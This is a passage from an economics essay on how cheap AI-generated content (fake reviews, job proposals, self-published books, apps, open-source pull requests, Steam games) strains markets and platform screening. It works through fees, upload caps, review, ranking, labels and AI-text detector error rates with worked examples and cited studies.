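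Suppose 100 sellers each offer one product, and buyers cannot tell which 70 are good. A good product is worth 10 to buyers and costs 6 to make, while a bad one is worth nothing and costs almost nothing to make. Buyers pay the average value, 7, so a good seller earns 1 and a bad seller earns about 7. That profit attracts 20 more bad sellers. Now only 70 of 120 products are good, so the price falls to 5.83 and the good sellers leave. Buyers learn that only bad products remain and stop buying. The 20 extra products cost almost nothing to make, but they ended 70 good sales that each created 4 of value, a loss of 280.

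Cheaper production also helps honest sellers. If AI cut the cost of a good product from 6 to 3, honest sellers would stay in the market as long as at least three products in ten were good. The market is in danger only if bad products multiply faster than the cost of good ones falls.

Harmful products make a collapse more likely. Suppose a good product is worth 10 to buyers and a bad one does 10 of damage, as a wrong medical guide might. If a share q of products is good, buyers will pay only 10q − 10(1 − q). Once q falls below 0.8, that price drops below 6 and good sellers leave.

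### What usually prevents a collapse

Most online markets contain plenty of bad products and still work, partly because buyers can get refunds. Suppose half the products are worth 10 to buyers and the rest are worth nothing. Without refunds, buyers will pay 5, which is too little for sellers of good products. If half the people who buy a bad product get a refund, buyers will pay 6.67, which is enough to keep those sellers in the market. But sellers of bad products still keep 3.33 per sale on average, so refunds protect the market without discouraging cheap rubbish. Refunds also help only buyers who notice the fault.

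Repeat purchases give sellers a reason to be honest. At a price of 7, an honest seller earns 1 on every sale and a cheat earns 7 once, so honesty is more profitable if the customer buys more than seven times. Reputation gives sellers the same reason to be honest with new customers, who can learn from earlier buyers' reviews. This works only if the reviews are genuine and a seller with a bad reputation can't easily start again under a new name.

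Free samples let buyers judge for themselves. Sellers can provide them cheaply for digital goods, and they work well when the sample resembles the rest, as with a comic or a game. The opening pages of a medical guide show whether the author writes clearly but not whether the advice is right.

AI weakens several of these protections at once. A fluent opening chapter used to be a sign that somebody had taken trouble over the book, but now it is a very weak one. An invented author like the historian Blake Whiting has no reputation to lose, and a new pen name is free. Sellers can also use AI to write their reviews.

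### When a good letter stops meaning anything

Buyers can sometimes infer hidden quality from something that is harder for bad sellers to do than for good ones. The economist Michael Spence called this *signalling*. It stops working if bad sellers can do the same thing just as easily.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies written job proposals, a signal that AI made easy to produce. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, such as building a website, and workers reply with a price and a short proposal. The paper covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between 2021 and 2024. Galdin and Silbert used an AI model to score about 1.6 million of the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the particular job.

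Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of a minute and a half reading a job post and writing the proposal. Those who spent longer wrote more closely tailored proposals and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A proposal one standard deviation better than average raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67.

In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals with one click. Its proposals scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. By mid-2024 a better proposal was worth only $14.85 and no longer predicted how well the job would go. The average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29, but employers seem to have considered only about 17, up from 12.

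Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without any written signals. Employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19 percent less often and workers from the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Total welfare fell by only 1 percent. Workers' welfare fell by 4 percent, while employers gained slightly because workers who couldn't stand out had to compete on price, and the lower prices more than offset the loss of ability. In the simulation, losing the signals mostly shifted jobs and income away from able workers and caused little waste.

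The simulation also assumes that the same workers keep applying. In Akerlof's model, the market collapses because good sellers leave, so a study that rules out their exit will miss the largest possible loss.

### Reviews that sellers buy or generate

Sellers faked reviews long before AI could write them. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) examines private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. A 2021 version of the paper describes about 23 such groups a day, with some 16,000 members each. A reviewer buys the product, posts five stars and gets a full refund. For about 15 percent of the products, the reviewer also received a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the reviewer buys the product, Amazon marks the review as a verified purchase. Amazon eventually deleted about half the reviews of these products, but only after an average of more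 than 100 days.

The summary article *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* reports that products' sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week once their sellers began recruiting fake reviewers. After the recruiting stopped, the average rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks, and one-star reviews became much more common. If good sellers had been using fake reviews to get noticed, genuine buyers would have kept the ratings high.

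*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) uses the same kind of data to estimate what fake reviews cost shoppers. Fake reviews cause misinformation, which leads people to buy worse products, and mistrust, which leads them to doubt honest ratings too. Together these cost consumers about $0.24, or 1 percent of the median purchase price, and nearly all of the harm came from misinformation. In a simulation where shoppers mistrusted ratings although no reviews were fake, they were slightly better off because sellers of good products had to cut their prices.

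As on Freelancer.com, sellers of good products bear most of the losses from mistrust. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports that sellers who bought reviews sold 27.2 percent more units, while honest sellers sold 4.4 percent fewer.

An experiment produced a much larger estimate of the harm to buyers. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, asked 10,000 people in the United Kingdom to choose among five products, one inferior and one superior, on a copy of Amazon. According to Gandhi and colleagues, fake reviews cost these shoppers 12 cents for every dollar spent. The experiment didn't allow prices to respond, and its shoppers may have seen fake reviews more often than real shoppers do. The average loss on Amazon is therefore probably closer to 1 percent, and the loss where fakes are common closer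 to 12 percent.

It is harder to tell how many reviews AI now writes. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for signs of AI use in 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. They compared the weeks before and after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a model, using reviews that Trustpilot links to confirmed purchases as a control group. Relative to these verified reviews, the share of one-star reviews among unverified ones rose by 0.34 percentage points after the ten dates, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points.

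Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms used AI to attack competitors rather than to praise themselves. They add that Trustpilot removes about 6 percent of reviews as fake, and may catch self-praise more easily than attacks. Another explanation is that real customers used the new models to write their complaints. The number of reviews didn't measurably rise, which fits poorly with a large increase in fake reviews.

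The effect is also small. At roughly 8,000 unverified reviews a day, an increase of 0.34 percentage points would be about 27 extra one-star reviews a day across the whole site. This estimate covers only the immediate response to new models, so total AI use could be much larger.

New models caused the shift rather than price cuts, probably because text was already almost free. At OpenAI's price in March 2023, a dollar bought more than a thousand 33-word reviews, the average length on Trustpilot. That is far cheaper than refunding a whole product, but the saving applies only where anyone can post. A verified review still requires a purchase, and AI hasn't made purchases cheaper. This remaining expense may explain why reviews haven't lost their value as quickly as job applications.

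### Borrowed names and hidden faults

A known author's name is normally a reliable sign of quality, which gives others a reason to use it falsely. In 2023 the publishing expert Jane Friedman found books on Amazon under her name that she hadn't written and that AI had probably produced. Axios' *AI-generated books are infiltrating online bookstores* reports that Amazon first asked whether she had trademarked her name, and removed the books only after her complaint attracted attention. Friedman wondered what authors with smaller profiles would do. A reader who buys such a book loses the money they paid, and may stop buying Friedman's books because they think she has become careless.

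The same article describes AI-made travel guides full of unreliable information, along with AI titles on cooking, crafts and medicine. A traveller soon notices that a restaurant doesn't exist, but a patient who follows wrong medical advice may blame the illness instead of the book. Star ratings are therefore least reliable for books such as medical guides, which can do the most harm.

Even the seller of an AI-written app may not know about its faults. Akerlof's used-car dealer knows which cars are lemons, but a vibe coder checks an app by running it, and an app can run normally while letting strangers read its users' data. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports security failures in apps that people were already using. The researchers stopped collecting cases once they saw a pattern, so their review establishes that such failures happen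 but not how often. Even an honest seller can't warn buyers about an unknown fault, and the app may collect good reviews until the data leaks.

### Receivers do the checking

When the effort someone puts into a submission is no longer a sign of its quality, somebody else has to check it. This is easiest to see in open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and a few maintainers decide which to accept.

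The curl project maintains a data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations. It used to pay people who reported security flaws, which gave them a reason to send in anything that looked plausible. Suppose a sender can produce a report with AI in two minutes, a maintainer needs an hour to check it, and the project pays $500 for a real flaw. If one report in 100 is right, the sender earns $150 an hour, and the maintainers spend 100 hours per real flaw.

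According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* (2026), curl received seven reports within 16 hours in January 2026. Some described real bugs, but none identified a security vulnerability. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments to remove the incentive. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg writes that the slop gave way to "high quality chaos" from about March. The reports had become good, but there were still a great many to check.

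Other projects receive unwanted code. Maintainers in a Linux Foundation survey estimated that a quarter of incoming pull requests may be AI slop (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*), and they now name burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). These are maintainers' impressions, and they may misjudge some submissions. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. The number of these requests rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026, and senders disclosed using AI in 14 percent of them. Maintainers usually gave no reason for rejecting the work, and the reasons they did give ranged from code that wouldn't build to "looks AI to me".

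Career advancement is also a motive. A maintainer who writes as Neil argues in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026) that employers value accepted contributions. A job seeker can now ask Claude to find interesting projects, look for problems in them and submit the fixes, without ever using the software. Contributions, like job proposals, used to take enough effort to be a credible signal, but now the maintainer does most of the work.

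*My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) describes contributors who submit ten or more pull requests in a day. When Lamb comments, the replies often arrive within minutes and read like unedited AI text. Lamb can prompt an AI system directly, so a contributor who only relays messages adds work and no value.

### Who benefits from a familiar name

Buyers who can't judge a product may choose a maker they know. A new maker of good products then has to sell at a loss until people learn to trust the name. In the lemons example, if half of all unknown products are good, the newcomer gets 5 for something that costs 6 to make. If it takes 50 sales to become known, the newcomer loses 50 in total. If only one unknown product in ten is good, the price falls to 1 and the total loss rises to 250. A flood of bad products can therefore make it more expensive for good makers to get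 started, even while AI makes their products cheaper to create. Authors and app makers can give copies away, but they still have to find 50 people willing to spend time on an unknown name.

The clearest evidence of such a retreat comes from Freelancer.com. As written proposals lost value, a worker whose reputation was one standard deviation lower had to bid $46.24 less to be equally attractive to employers, up from $27.96. Reputation helps predict how a job will turn out, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible facts about a worker together explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Employers are relying more on a signal that reveals little about ability and that newcomers can't have.

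Shoppers who distrust reviews don't necessarily choose better. UCLA Anderson Review reports that in the research on Amazon, these shoppers often picked sponsored or expensive products as the best and were especially suspicious of five-star ratings, which many honest sellers have earned. Almost none of the sellers who bought reviews were well-known brands, and He and colleagues cite research showing that reviews matter more to small independent firms. If people stop believing reviews, small firms, including honest ones, lose the most.

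E-book readers haven't yet retreated in this way. AI books, which come disproportionately from new authors, gained readers between 2023 and 2025. But a $5 novel is a small risk, and readers can spot a bad one within a chapter. Buyers seem more likely to retreat from medical guides or apps that hold bank details, where a mistake does far more harm than wasting the purchase price.

Open-source maintainers have begun to limit whose contributions they consider. Lamb used to review newcomers' code first, because teaching them was an investment in the community, but now puts people who use the software first. Newcomers lose the attention of experienced programmers, although Lamb thinks AI tools now teach beginners better than overworked maintainers can. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, reports that GitHub now lets projects restrict pull requests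 to collaborators they have already approved. Chiang argues that this reduces submissions but does not solve the problem of trust. The attackers behind two serious cases of sabotage, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, released their malicious code from accounts that other developers already trusted.

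## Should platforms limit what gets in, or only what gets seen?

A shop that sells books, games or apps could shut out strangers, as some open-source projects now do. More gently, it could charge sellers for entry, cap how much each one uploads or check every product before sale. It could also admit everything but show buyers very little of it.

### What a fee should be

A fee can stand in for the sales that newcomers take from others and ignore. In the Cournot example, people enter until S/(N + 1)² equals the creation cost K plus the fee, and total welfare is highest when (N + 1)³ equals S/K. Both conditions hold if

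*K + fee = S^(1/3) × K^(2/3).*

With S = 1, the best fee is about 3.6 times the creation cost at K = 0.01 and about 20 times at K = 0.0001. If S is $15,000, that is about $550 for a product that costs $150 to create and about $31 for one that costs $1.50. As creation gets cheaper, the fee rises as a multiple of K but falls in dollars, because cheap duplicates waste less. A platform that had the right fee before AI would therefore have to lower it. The fee should be higher if listings also burden other people. If each listing takes $15 worth of buyers' time and the platform's checking, the best fee for the $1.50 product is about $158.

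In the town where every guide sells for $6 and costs $1.50 to write, free entry brought in 400 identical guides. If the shop charged $100 per guide, only five authors would enter. Total spending on writing would fall from $600 to $7.50, and the $500 in fees would be a transfer to the shop. The marsh guide would survive because its 20 buyers bring in $120. The guide for five stamp collectors would not, although it would be worth much more than the $1.50 it costs to write.

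A fee does more damage when nobody can tell which products will succeed. Suppose, as before, that a new book costs $1.50 to write and earns $50 on average because one in 100 becomes a favourite. Any fee above $48.50 then stops people writing, and readers lose the favourites too. Refunding the fee to successful authors hardly helps, since a $100 fee refunded for one book in 100 still costs $99 on average.

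Fees work better if makers know their odds of success, as they do in Chen and Zhang's model, because a small fee then keeps out the least suitable products.

### Five games a year

The best-known case of strict licensing followed a glut of video games. In the early 1980s any company could make games for the Atari 2600 console, and by 1983 American shops had far more cartridges than they could sell. They sold off the surplus for a few dollars a cartridge, which made it hard to sell a good new game at full price. By the usual estimate, US home video game sales fell about 97 percent in two years, although cheap home computers also took customers away.

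Nintendo brought its console to America in 1985 with a chip that blocked unlicensed cartridges. Licensed publishers could release only five games a year. Nintendo manufactured the cartridges, and publishers had to order and pay for them in advance, so a publisher that misjudged a game lost its own money. The five-game limit gave publishers a reason to pick their best work, but Konami got around it by publishing extra games through a second company, Ultra Games.

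The market recovered, but Nintendo's own games were also very popular, so we can't tell how much the licences contributed. The crash is also a poor guide to e-books and apps, which leave shops with no unsold stock to dump.

Licensing can also keep out too much. In *Platform governance*, a theoretical paper on how marketplaces set their rules, Teh notes that console makers sell the machine at roughly cost and earn their money from game developers, who pay for development kits and make a payment per game. In the model, such a platform admits too few games, to protect the profits of the developers who pay it. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo turn many developers away, which fits the model but would also fit a sensible policy of excluding bad games.

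### Steam's $100

Steam, the largest shop for PC games, moved in the opposite direction. Its owner, Valve, used to let players vote on which independent games to admit, through a programme called Greenlight. Developers paid $100 once and could submit as many games as they liked, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve confirm Steam Direct publishing fee*. Valve concluded that submissions had cluttered the system and that charging for each game would deter developers who weren't serious, as Tom's Hardware's *Valve’s Steam Direct Publishing Service Is Now Live* explains. When Greenlight closed in June 2017, 3,400 submissions were still waiting.

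Valve considered fees of up to $5,000 per game but chose $100, the lowest figure in its range, according to PC Gamer's *Valve reveals Steam Direct fee, upcoming changes to the store*. It returns the fee once a game has brought in $1,000.

| Period | New games on Steam |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,645 |
| 2022 | 12,252 |
| 2023 | 14,041 |
| 2024 | 18,515 |
| 2025 | 21,404 |
| 2026, to December 5 | 30,527 |

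All these counts come from the tracking site SteamDB. Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026) reports the 2016 count, 3DM's *steam上半年发布游戏已超1.2万 连续7年刷新记录* (2026) reports the 2022 to 2025 counts, and Indie Tooling's *Steam passed 30,000 new games this year. Most of them won't matter* (2026) reports the latest count.

The increase doesn't show that fees fail to limit entry, because Valve dropped the vote and kept the fee at $100, which lowered the overall barrier. Releases had already more than doubled by 2022, before AI could do much of the work of making a game, though AI has contributed heavily since. In November 2026 alone, Steam gained more games than in all of 2016, and developers disclosed using generative AI in 53 percent of them.

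*Steam上萬款作品數據！AI遊戲數量暴增 真正賺錢仍是極少數* (楊, 2026) describes a study of 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. Monthly releases of games that disclosed AI use rose from about 13 to 530, and those of other games from about 1,030 to 1,320. By those averages, AI games made up 64 percent of the growth, at the low end of the study's range of 60 to 90 percent. Some of these games would have been made anyway, because developers must disclose AI use even if it is only for a few pictures.

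Many developers never get their $100 back. GamesRadar+'s *Over 5,000 games released on Steam this year didn't make enough money* reports estimates for 2025 by the research firm Gamalytic. About 40 percent of the games it covered earned less than the fee, and the bottom 30 percent averaged $37. Two-thirds earned less than the $1,000 needed for a refund, so the fee cost entrants about $66 each on average. Yet 8 percent earned over $100,000. In the study that 楊 describes, the top 1 percent of games took about 94 percent of all revenue. With revenue so concentrated, a developer may sensibly pay $100 for a small chance of a large return, and many others are presumably hobbyists or overoptimistic.

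A $5,000 fee would have kept out most failures, but also some successes. Morris (2017) reports that over 100 games admitted through Greenlight had sales of at least $1 million, and not all of their makers could have known beforehand that they would sell so well. Nearly half of the games released in 2025 had fewer than ten reviews, but the number with at least 100 reviews has been growing since 2020, according to GamingOnLinux's *Over 19000 games have released on Steam in 2025* (2025). Cheap entry seems to be giving players more games that they actually play, though Steam's growing audience may explain part of the rise.

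### Three books a day

In September 2023, Amazon cut its limit for self-publishing authors to three new titles a day. It wouldn't disclose the previous limit, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day*. Publishers Weekly's *KDP will limit daily number of new titles* reports that Amazon said it had seen no spike in publishing and expected the change to affect very few people, who could ask for an exception.

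The big advantage of a cap on uploads over a fee is that it doesn't affect an author with a single book, so a guide for stamp collectors can still be published. The cap restricts only people who upload in bulk, and it gives them a reason to drop their worst books if they can tell which those are.

But a limit of three books a day still allows 1,095 a year, more than 200 times what Nintendo allowed a publisher. Even the current limit of ten a week allows 520 a year, so about 3,100 people publishing at the limit could have produced all of the roughly 1.6 million AI books of 2025. Monthly releases tripled while the cap was in force, so it clearly didn't hold back the total. A much lower cap, such as one book a month, might limit it, but prolific romance novelists would also be restricted, and people could evade the cap by opening accounts in other people's names.

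### Reading every submission

Apple checks every app and update before sale. According to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, it reviewed 9.1 million submissions that year and rejected 2.09 million, or 23 percent. It later approved about 387,000 of those, presumably mostly after developers fixed the problems. Over 371,000 submissions copied other apps, were spam or misled users, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

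The 2025 total comes to about 175,000 submissions a week. 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines* reports that in June 2026 Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, spoke of well over 1,000 an hour. By October Apple was processing 378,000 a week, or about 2,250 an hour, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026). At ten minutes each, human review would take nearly 1,600 full-time reviewers.

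Small game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that Apple now takes up to several weeks to approve their apps, while Google still approves the same apps within a day or so. Apple says its average review takes 1.5 days. Both can be true because Apple now reviews updates to existing apps first, and minor updates take 14 hours on average. About a fifth of submissions in 2025 seem to have been new apps, counting roughly 600,000 released and 1.2 million rejected. If that share still holds and all other submissions take 14 hours, new apps must wait about five days on average to bring the overall average to 1.5 days, and some wait much longer. The flood of new apps therefore causes the longest delays for other new apps, including good ones.

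Apple has also expanded its use of automation. One studio said that it had received mistaken rejections that looked automatic, and that Apple had flagged its games as copies because of generic rules of play or visual style. The app maker Lex Friedman (2026) complains in *The App Store review process needs fixing* that scam apps also get through, including a fake version of the password manager LastPass, while reviewers spend time on bug fixes from developers with a long clean record. Trusting those developers would save time, but developers can still misbehave after approval. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps whose makers had changed them after review, for instance from a puzzle into a tool for fraud.

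In 2026 Apple rewrote its rule on crowded categories. It will refuse new dating, flashlight, wallpaper or fortune-telling apps unless they offer something meaningfully different or better, and it may remove existing ones that nobody improves or that "do not attract customers". The first part requires reviewers to tell a marsh guide from the hundredth copy of another app, which a flat fee can't do. But they have to judge before anyone has used the app, and information like that available to record labels predicted only about a third of the differences in songs' popularity. Removing apps after they have failed to attract users doesn't require a forecast, so it keeps more of the random long tail, though it could still delete a useful app with 20 devoted users.

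Apple has also blocked updates to some vibe-coding apps, which let people build other apps on an iPhone, according to AppleInsider. Apple relies on a rule that an app may not download or run code that changes its own features, but generating new code on request is the purpose of these tools, as The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* points out. The rule protects users from software that nobody has checked. It may also add to the flood of apps, because a person who could have made a private tool on the phone has to send it to the store's reviewers or build it as a web page.

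### Admit everything, show little

Most apps that pass review are rarely seen anyway. According to Apple's transparency report, in an average week of 2025 about 164,000 apps, under 8 percent of the 2.17 million in the store, appeared among the first ten results of at least 1,000 searches. Steam also limits which games get seen. According to 3DM, it began in mid-2026 to require that 100,000 players save a game to their wishlists before it can appear among the popular upcoming releases.

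Ranking can use evidence that a platform lacks when it decides what to let in, such as how earlier buyers fared. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested this on eBay. They scored each seller by the share of all sales that received positive feedback, because many unhappy buyers leave no feedback. Then they changed the search results for randomly chosen shoppers to show more of the better sellers. Those shoppers were significantly more likely to buy on eBay again, Chicago Booth reports. eBay removed no sellers, and a poor seller who improved could rise in the results again.

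A new product has no such record. If a shop ranks only by past sales, a new product stays at the bottom, where shoppers don't see it and so don't buy it. The shop has to get some shoppers to try unknown products, and the more of these there are, the fewer trials each gets. If there are ten times as many new books and the same number of shoppers willing to look at one, a book that used to get 100 trial readers gets ten, which is too few to recognise a book that one reader in 50 would love.

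So ranking alone may not be enough. Bai, Chen and colleagues studied the Chinese shopping site AliExpress, and their simulations suggest that fewer sellers, along with better information about them, could make buyers better off.

### Two kinds of mistake

Any screening process will reject some good products and admit some bad ones. Suppose developers submit 1,000 new apps. Ten would each be worth $10,000 to buyers, and the other 990 would each waste $20 of shoppers' time. If reviewers stop 90 percent of the bad apps and one of the ten good ones, shoppers save about $17,800 and lose $10,000, so the review is worthwhile if it costs less than about $7,800.

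If good ranking already hides most of the bad apps, so that each wastes only $5, the same reviewers save buyers about $4,500 but still cost them $10,000. Better ranking therefore weakens the case for screening out dull products. Ranking does much less against dangerous ones, because a fake banking app can rise in the rankings by looking like a good one. If ten of the 990 bad apps would each steal $5,000, stopping nine of them saves another $45,000. So it makes sense to check apps for fraud before sale and leave most judgments about merit to buyers.

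Wrong rejections and wrong admissions also hurt different people. When a platform rejects a good product, much of the loss falls on the product's maker and the rest on buyers, who can't complain because they never learn what they missed. The platform loses little, since most of those buyers will purchase something else from it. When a scam gets in, the victims complain and newspapers name the store. A platform that wants to avoid embarrassment will therefore tend to be too strict with unfamiliar apps that might cause a scandal. Hardly anyone complains about clutter, because each shopper loses only a few seconds to it.

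Appeals reveal only some of the errors. Developers appealed about 26,300 app removals in 2025, and Apple reversed 423, or under 2 percent. Apple says most of the removed apps were illegal or fraudulent. That may be right, but the reversal rate leaves out honest developers who gave up without appealing.

### When clutter pays

A platform that takes a commission can profit from being hard to search. In the earlier search example, sellers charged 0.2 when every product suited the buyer and 0.4 when only one in four did, because tired buyers stop comparing. A platform with a 30 percent commission would earn 0.06 per sale in the first case and 0.12 in the second. Buyers' surplus would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, so some would stop coming, but the platform would still earn more if fewer than half of them left.

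Teh models this conflict in general, describing each platform rule by its effect on the value buyers get and the margin sellers can charge. When copies cost little to make, a platform that earns a percentage of sales shares the sellers' interest in high margins. Teh applies this to Steam, which takes 30 percent, and concludes that Steam has little incentive to police quality strictly. According to Teh, Casner (2020) independently found that such a platform gains by making search harder.

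The result depends on the commission staying fixed. If Teh's platform can also choose its percentage, it prefers strict quality control, because it can raise prices through the commission instead of through clutter. But a commission raises prices this way only if copies cost something to supply. If a copy costs the seller 2 cents, the platform would have to take 99 percent to raise the seller's effective cost to $2 per copy, and no seller could then earn back the cost of creating the product. A fixed percentage is more realistic for e-books and apps, so clutter remains a concern.

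In Teh's model, platforms funded by subscriptions or outside advertisers earn more when more people visit, so they want low prices and easy searching. Charging sellers for visibility gives platforms the opposite incentive, as charging for entry does. A platform that sells the top places on the page also has less reason to improve the unpaid listings, since sellers pay more for the top when buyers can't easily find them further down. *Platform-Controlled Search and Distortions in Attention Allocation* (Cai, Gautier and Wolthoff, 2026) likewise finds that a platform funded by seller fees distorts which sellers get buyers' attention.

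A platform that earned money only from entry fees would set them too high, and could do more harm than the excess entry the fees were meant to correct. In the Cournot example with S = 1 and K = 0.01, the best fee is 0.036, which brings in three or four sellers. The most profitable fee is 0.24, which leaves one seller with a monopoly and gives the platform all its profit. Total welfare is then 0.365, compared with 0.405 when the platform charges no fee and nine sellers enter. At K = 0.0001 the gap is larger, 0.375 against 0.490.

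Valve's $100 fee fits a platform that earns mostly from commissions. Its 30 percent commission on one game with $1 million in sales equals the fees for 3,000 games. Developers bear the losses on games that fail, while Valve takes a share of sales from the hits, so it has a strong reason to keep entry open. Open entry also serves players if hits are hard to predict.

Repeat business also pushes platforms towards quality. A buyer who has a bad experience with one eBay seller may give up on eBay altogether, which mainly hurts eBay and its other sellers. This pressure is weaker when buyers have nowhere else to go. PC players can buy some games from more than one store, but in most countries iPhone owners have had only Apple's.

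### Gatekeepers with products of their own

The conflict of interest is clearest when a platform sells its own products beside everyone else's. A shop with a 30 percent commission earns $3 on another publisher's $10 e-book and the full $10 on its own, once the book is written. It therefore makes more money by giving its own book the top place, unless the rival would sell more than about 3.3 times as many copies there. Nintendo limited other publishers to five games a year while making games for the same console, and Amazon publishes books in the store where it ranks them.

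A platform's own products can also help buyers, since a platform that pays itself no commission can charge less. Apple's treatment of vibe-coding apps is harder to interpret, because while it was blocking updates to some of them, it added a coding agent to Xcode, its own programming tool for the Mac. Apps made in Xcode must still pass review before they reach the App Store, so the security argument is consistent, but the rule also weakens Apple's competitors.

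A shop may be favouring its own product if that product sells less often per view than rivals ranked below it, but usually only the shop has the figures to check this.

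## Can labels, detectors and certificates restore trust?

A product's origin, meaning who or what made it, is a separate question from its quality, and a tool for judging one may be useless for judging the other. For example, a shop can rank a book by how much readers liked it without knowing who or what wrote it. Buyers often want to know both origin and quality, and many treat one as evidence of the other.

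Origin is a weak signal of quality. In Reimers and Waldfogel's e-book sample, rated AI books average 4.22 stars and human-written ones 4.46. The gap is small, so a reader who refused all AI books would miss many good ones and still buy some bad ones. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with computer games, buyers were even willing to pay slightly more for AI-made games than for human-made ones. Some buyers also care about origin for its own sake. Most readers, for example, value a memoir less if nobody lived the life it describes, however well written it is.

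### Labels that sellers write themselves

The cheapest way to show whether a person or AI made a product is to ask the seller. Suppose, as in Akerlof's market for lemons, that a good book is worth 10 to a reader, a bad one is worth nothing, and readers can't tell them apart. Human authors write half the books and AI writes the rest, and 70 percent of the human books and 40 percent of the AI books are good. A good book costs 6 a copy to supply if a person wrote it and 3 if AI did.

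Without labels, readers pay 5.5, the average value, and good human authors leave. With truthful labels, readers pay 7 for a human-written book and 4 for an AI one, and good books of both kinds stay on sale. But an AI user who leaves off the label earns 3 more per copy. If more than half of AI users do this, the price of unlabelled books falls below 6 and good human authors leave.

Labels therefore depend on sellers having a reason to be honest. Goldberg and Lam think sellers on the stock-image site they studied have one, because most want to keep selling there and the site has tools for detecting AI images. They suggest that proper labelling helped AI and human-made pictures coexist, but they couldn't test this because the labelling rule never varied.

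Senders seem less honest when they have little to lose. For example, few of the open-source contributions that maintainers flagged as slop included a disclosure of AI use.

Amazon asks authors to declare AI-generated text, images and translations, even if they have edited them heavily, but not work in which AI only assisted. It doesn't show buyers the answers, so the declarations are useless to readers, but authors lose no sales by telling the truth.

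An accurate label can still mislead. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Readers seemed to assume that AI had done all the work, so they may trust a careful writer less for declaring a little help. In the games experiment, by contrast, telling buyers who had designed a game made no detectable difference to what they would pay. Labels may matter more when people have to rely on a claim than when they can try the product.

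### What a detector can establish

A shop that doesn't trust its sellers can run their work through a detector. A text detector scores how likely a passage is to be AI-written and flags it if the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human-written passages, including novel excerpts, news stories and product reviews, and on matching versions of each passage written by four AI models. The table shows the errors at a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's own scale from 0 to 1.

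| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa misses little AI text because it flags almost everything. This is why a detector's catch rate means nothing without its false-alarm rate.

Even a low false-alarm rate affects many people when the volume is large. Amazon receives about 300,000 new e-books a month. If half are human-written, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of those will mislabel 1,500 books a month. If every mislabeled book leads to an appeal that takes an hour to settle, Amazon needs about nine full-time staff to handle the appeals.

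Most flags would still be right. If the detector catches 90 percent of the AI books, it flags 135,000 of them, and only about one flag in 90 is wrong. But if only 2 percent of the 10,000 new books in some category are AI-made, the detector flags 180 AI books and 98 human ones. More than a third of its flags are then wrong, so it could be unfair to use in that category even if it is good enough for others.

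Pangram made no mistakes on the 1,000 human-written novel excerpts, but it could still make some on other texts. A detector that wrongly flags 0.3 percent of human texts would have about a one-in-20 chance of making no mistakes on that test, and it would flag 450 human-written e-books a month. The excerpts also came from English novels published before 2000, which may not resemble today's self-published romances.

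In a newer test, the research institute Epoch AI tried the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, including about a tenth of the fiction. All three caught nearly every AI passage written from a short prompt. Epoch AI then showed the AI models five passages by a particular author and asked for something new in the same style. Pangram missed 10 percent of these imitations, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent. Pangram missed only one in 99 of the fiction imitations but a quarter of the scientific ones.

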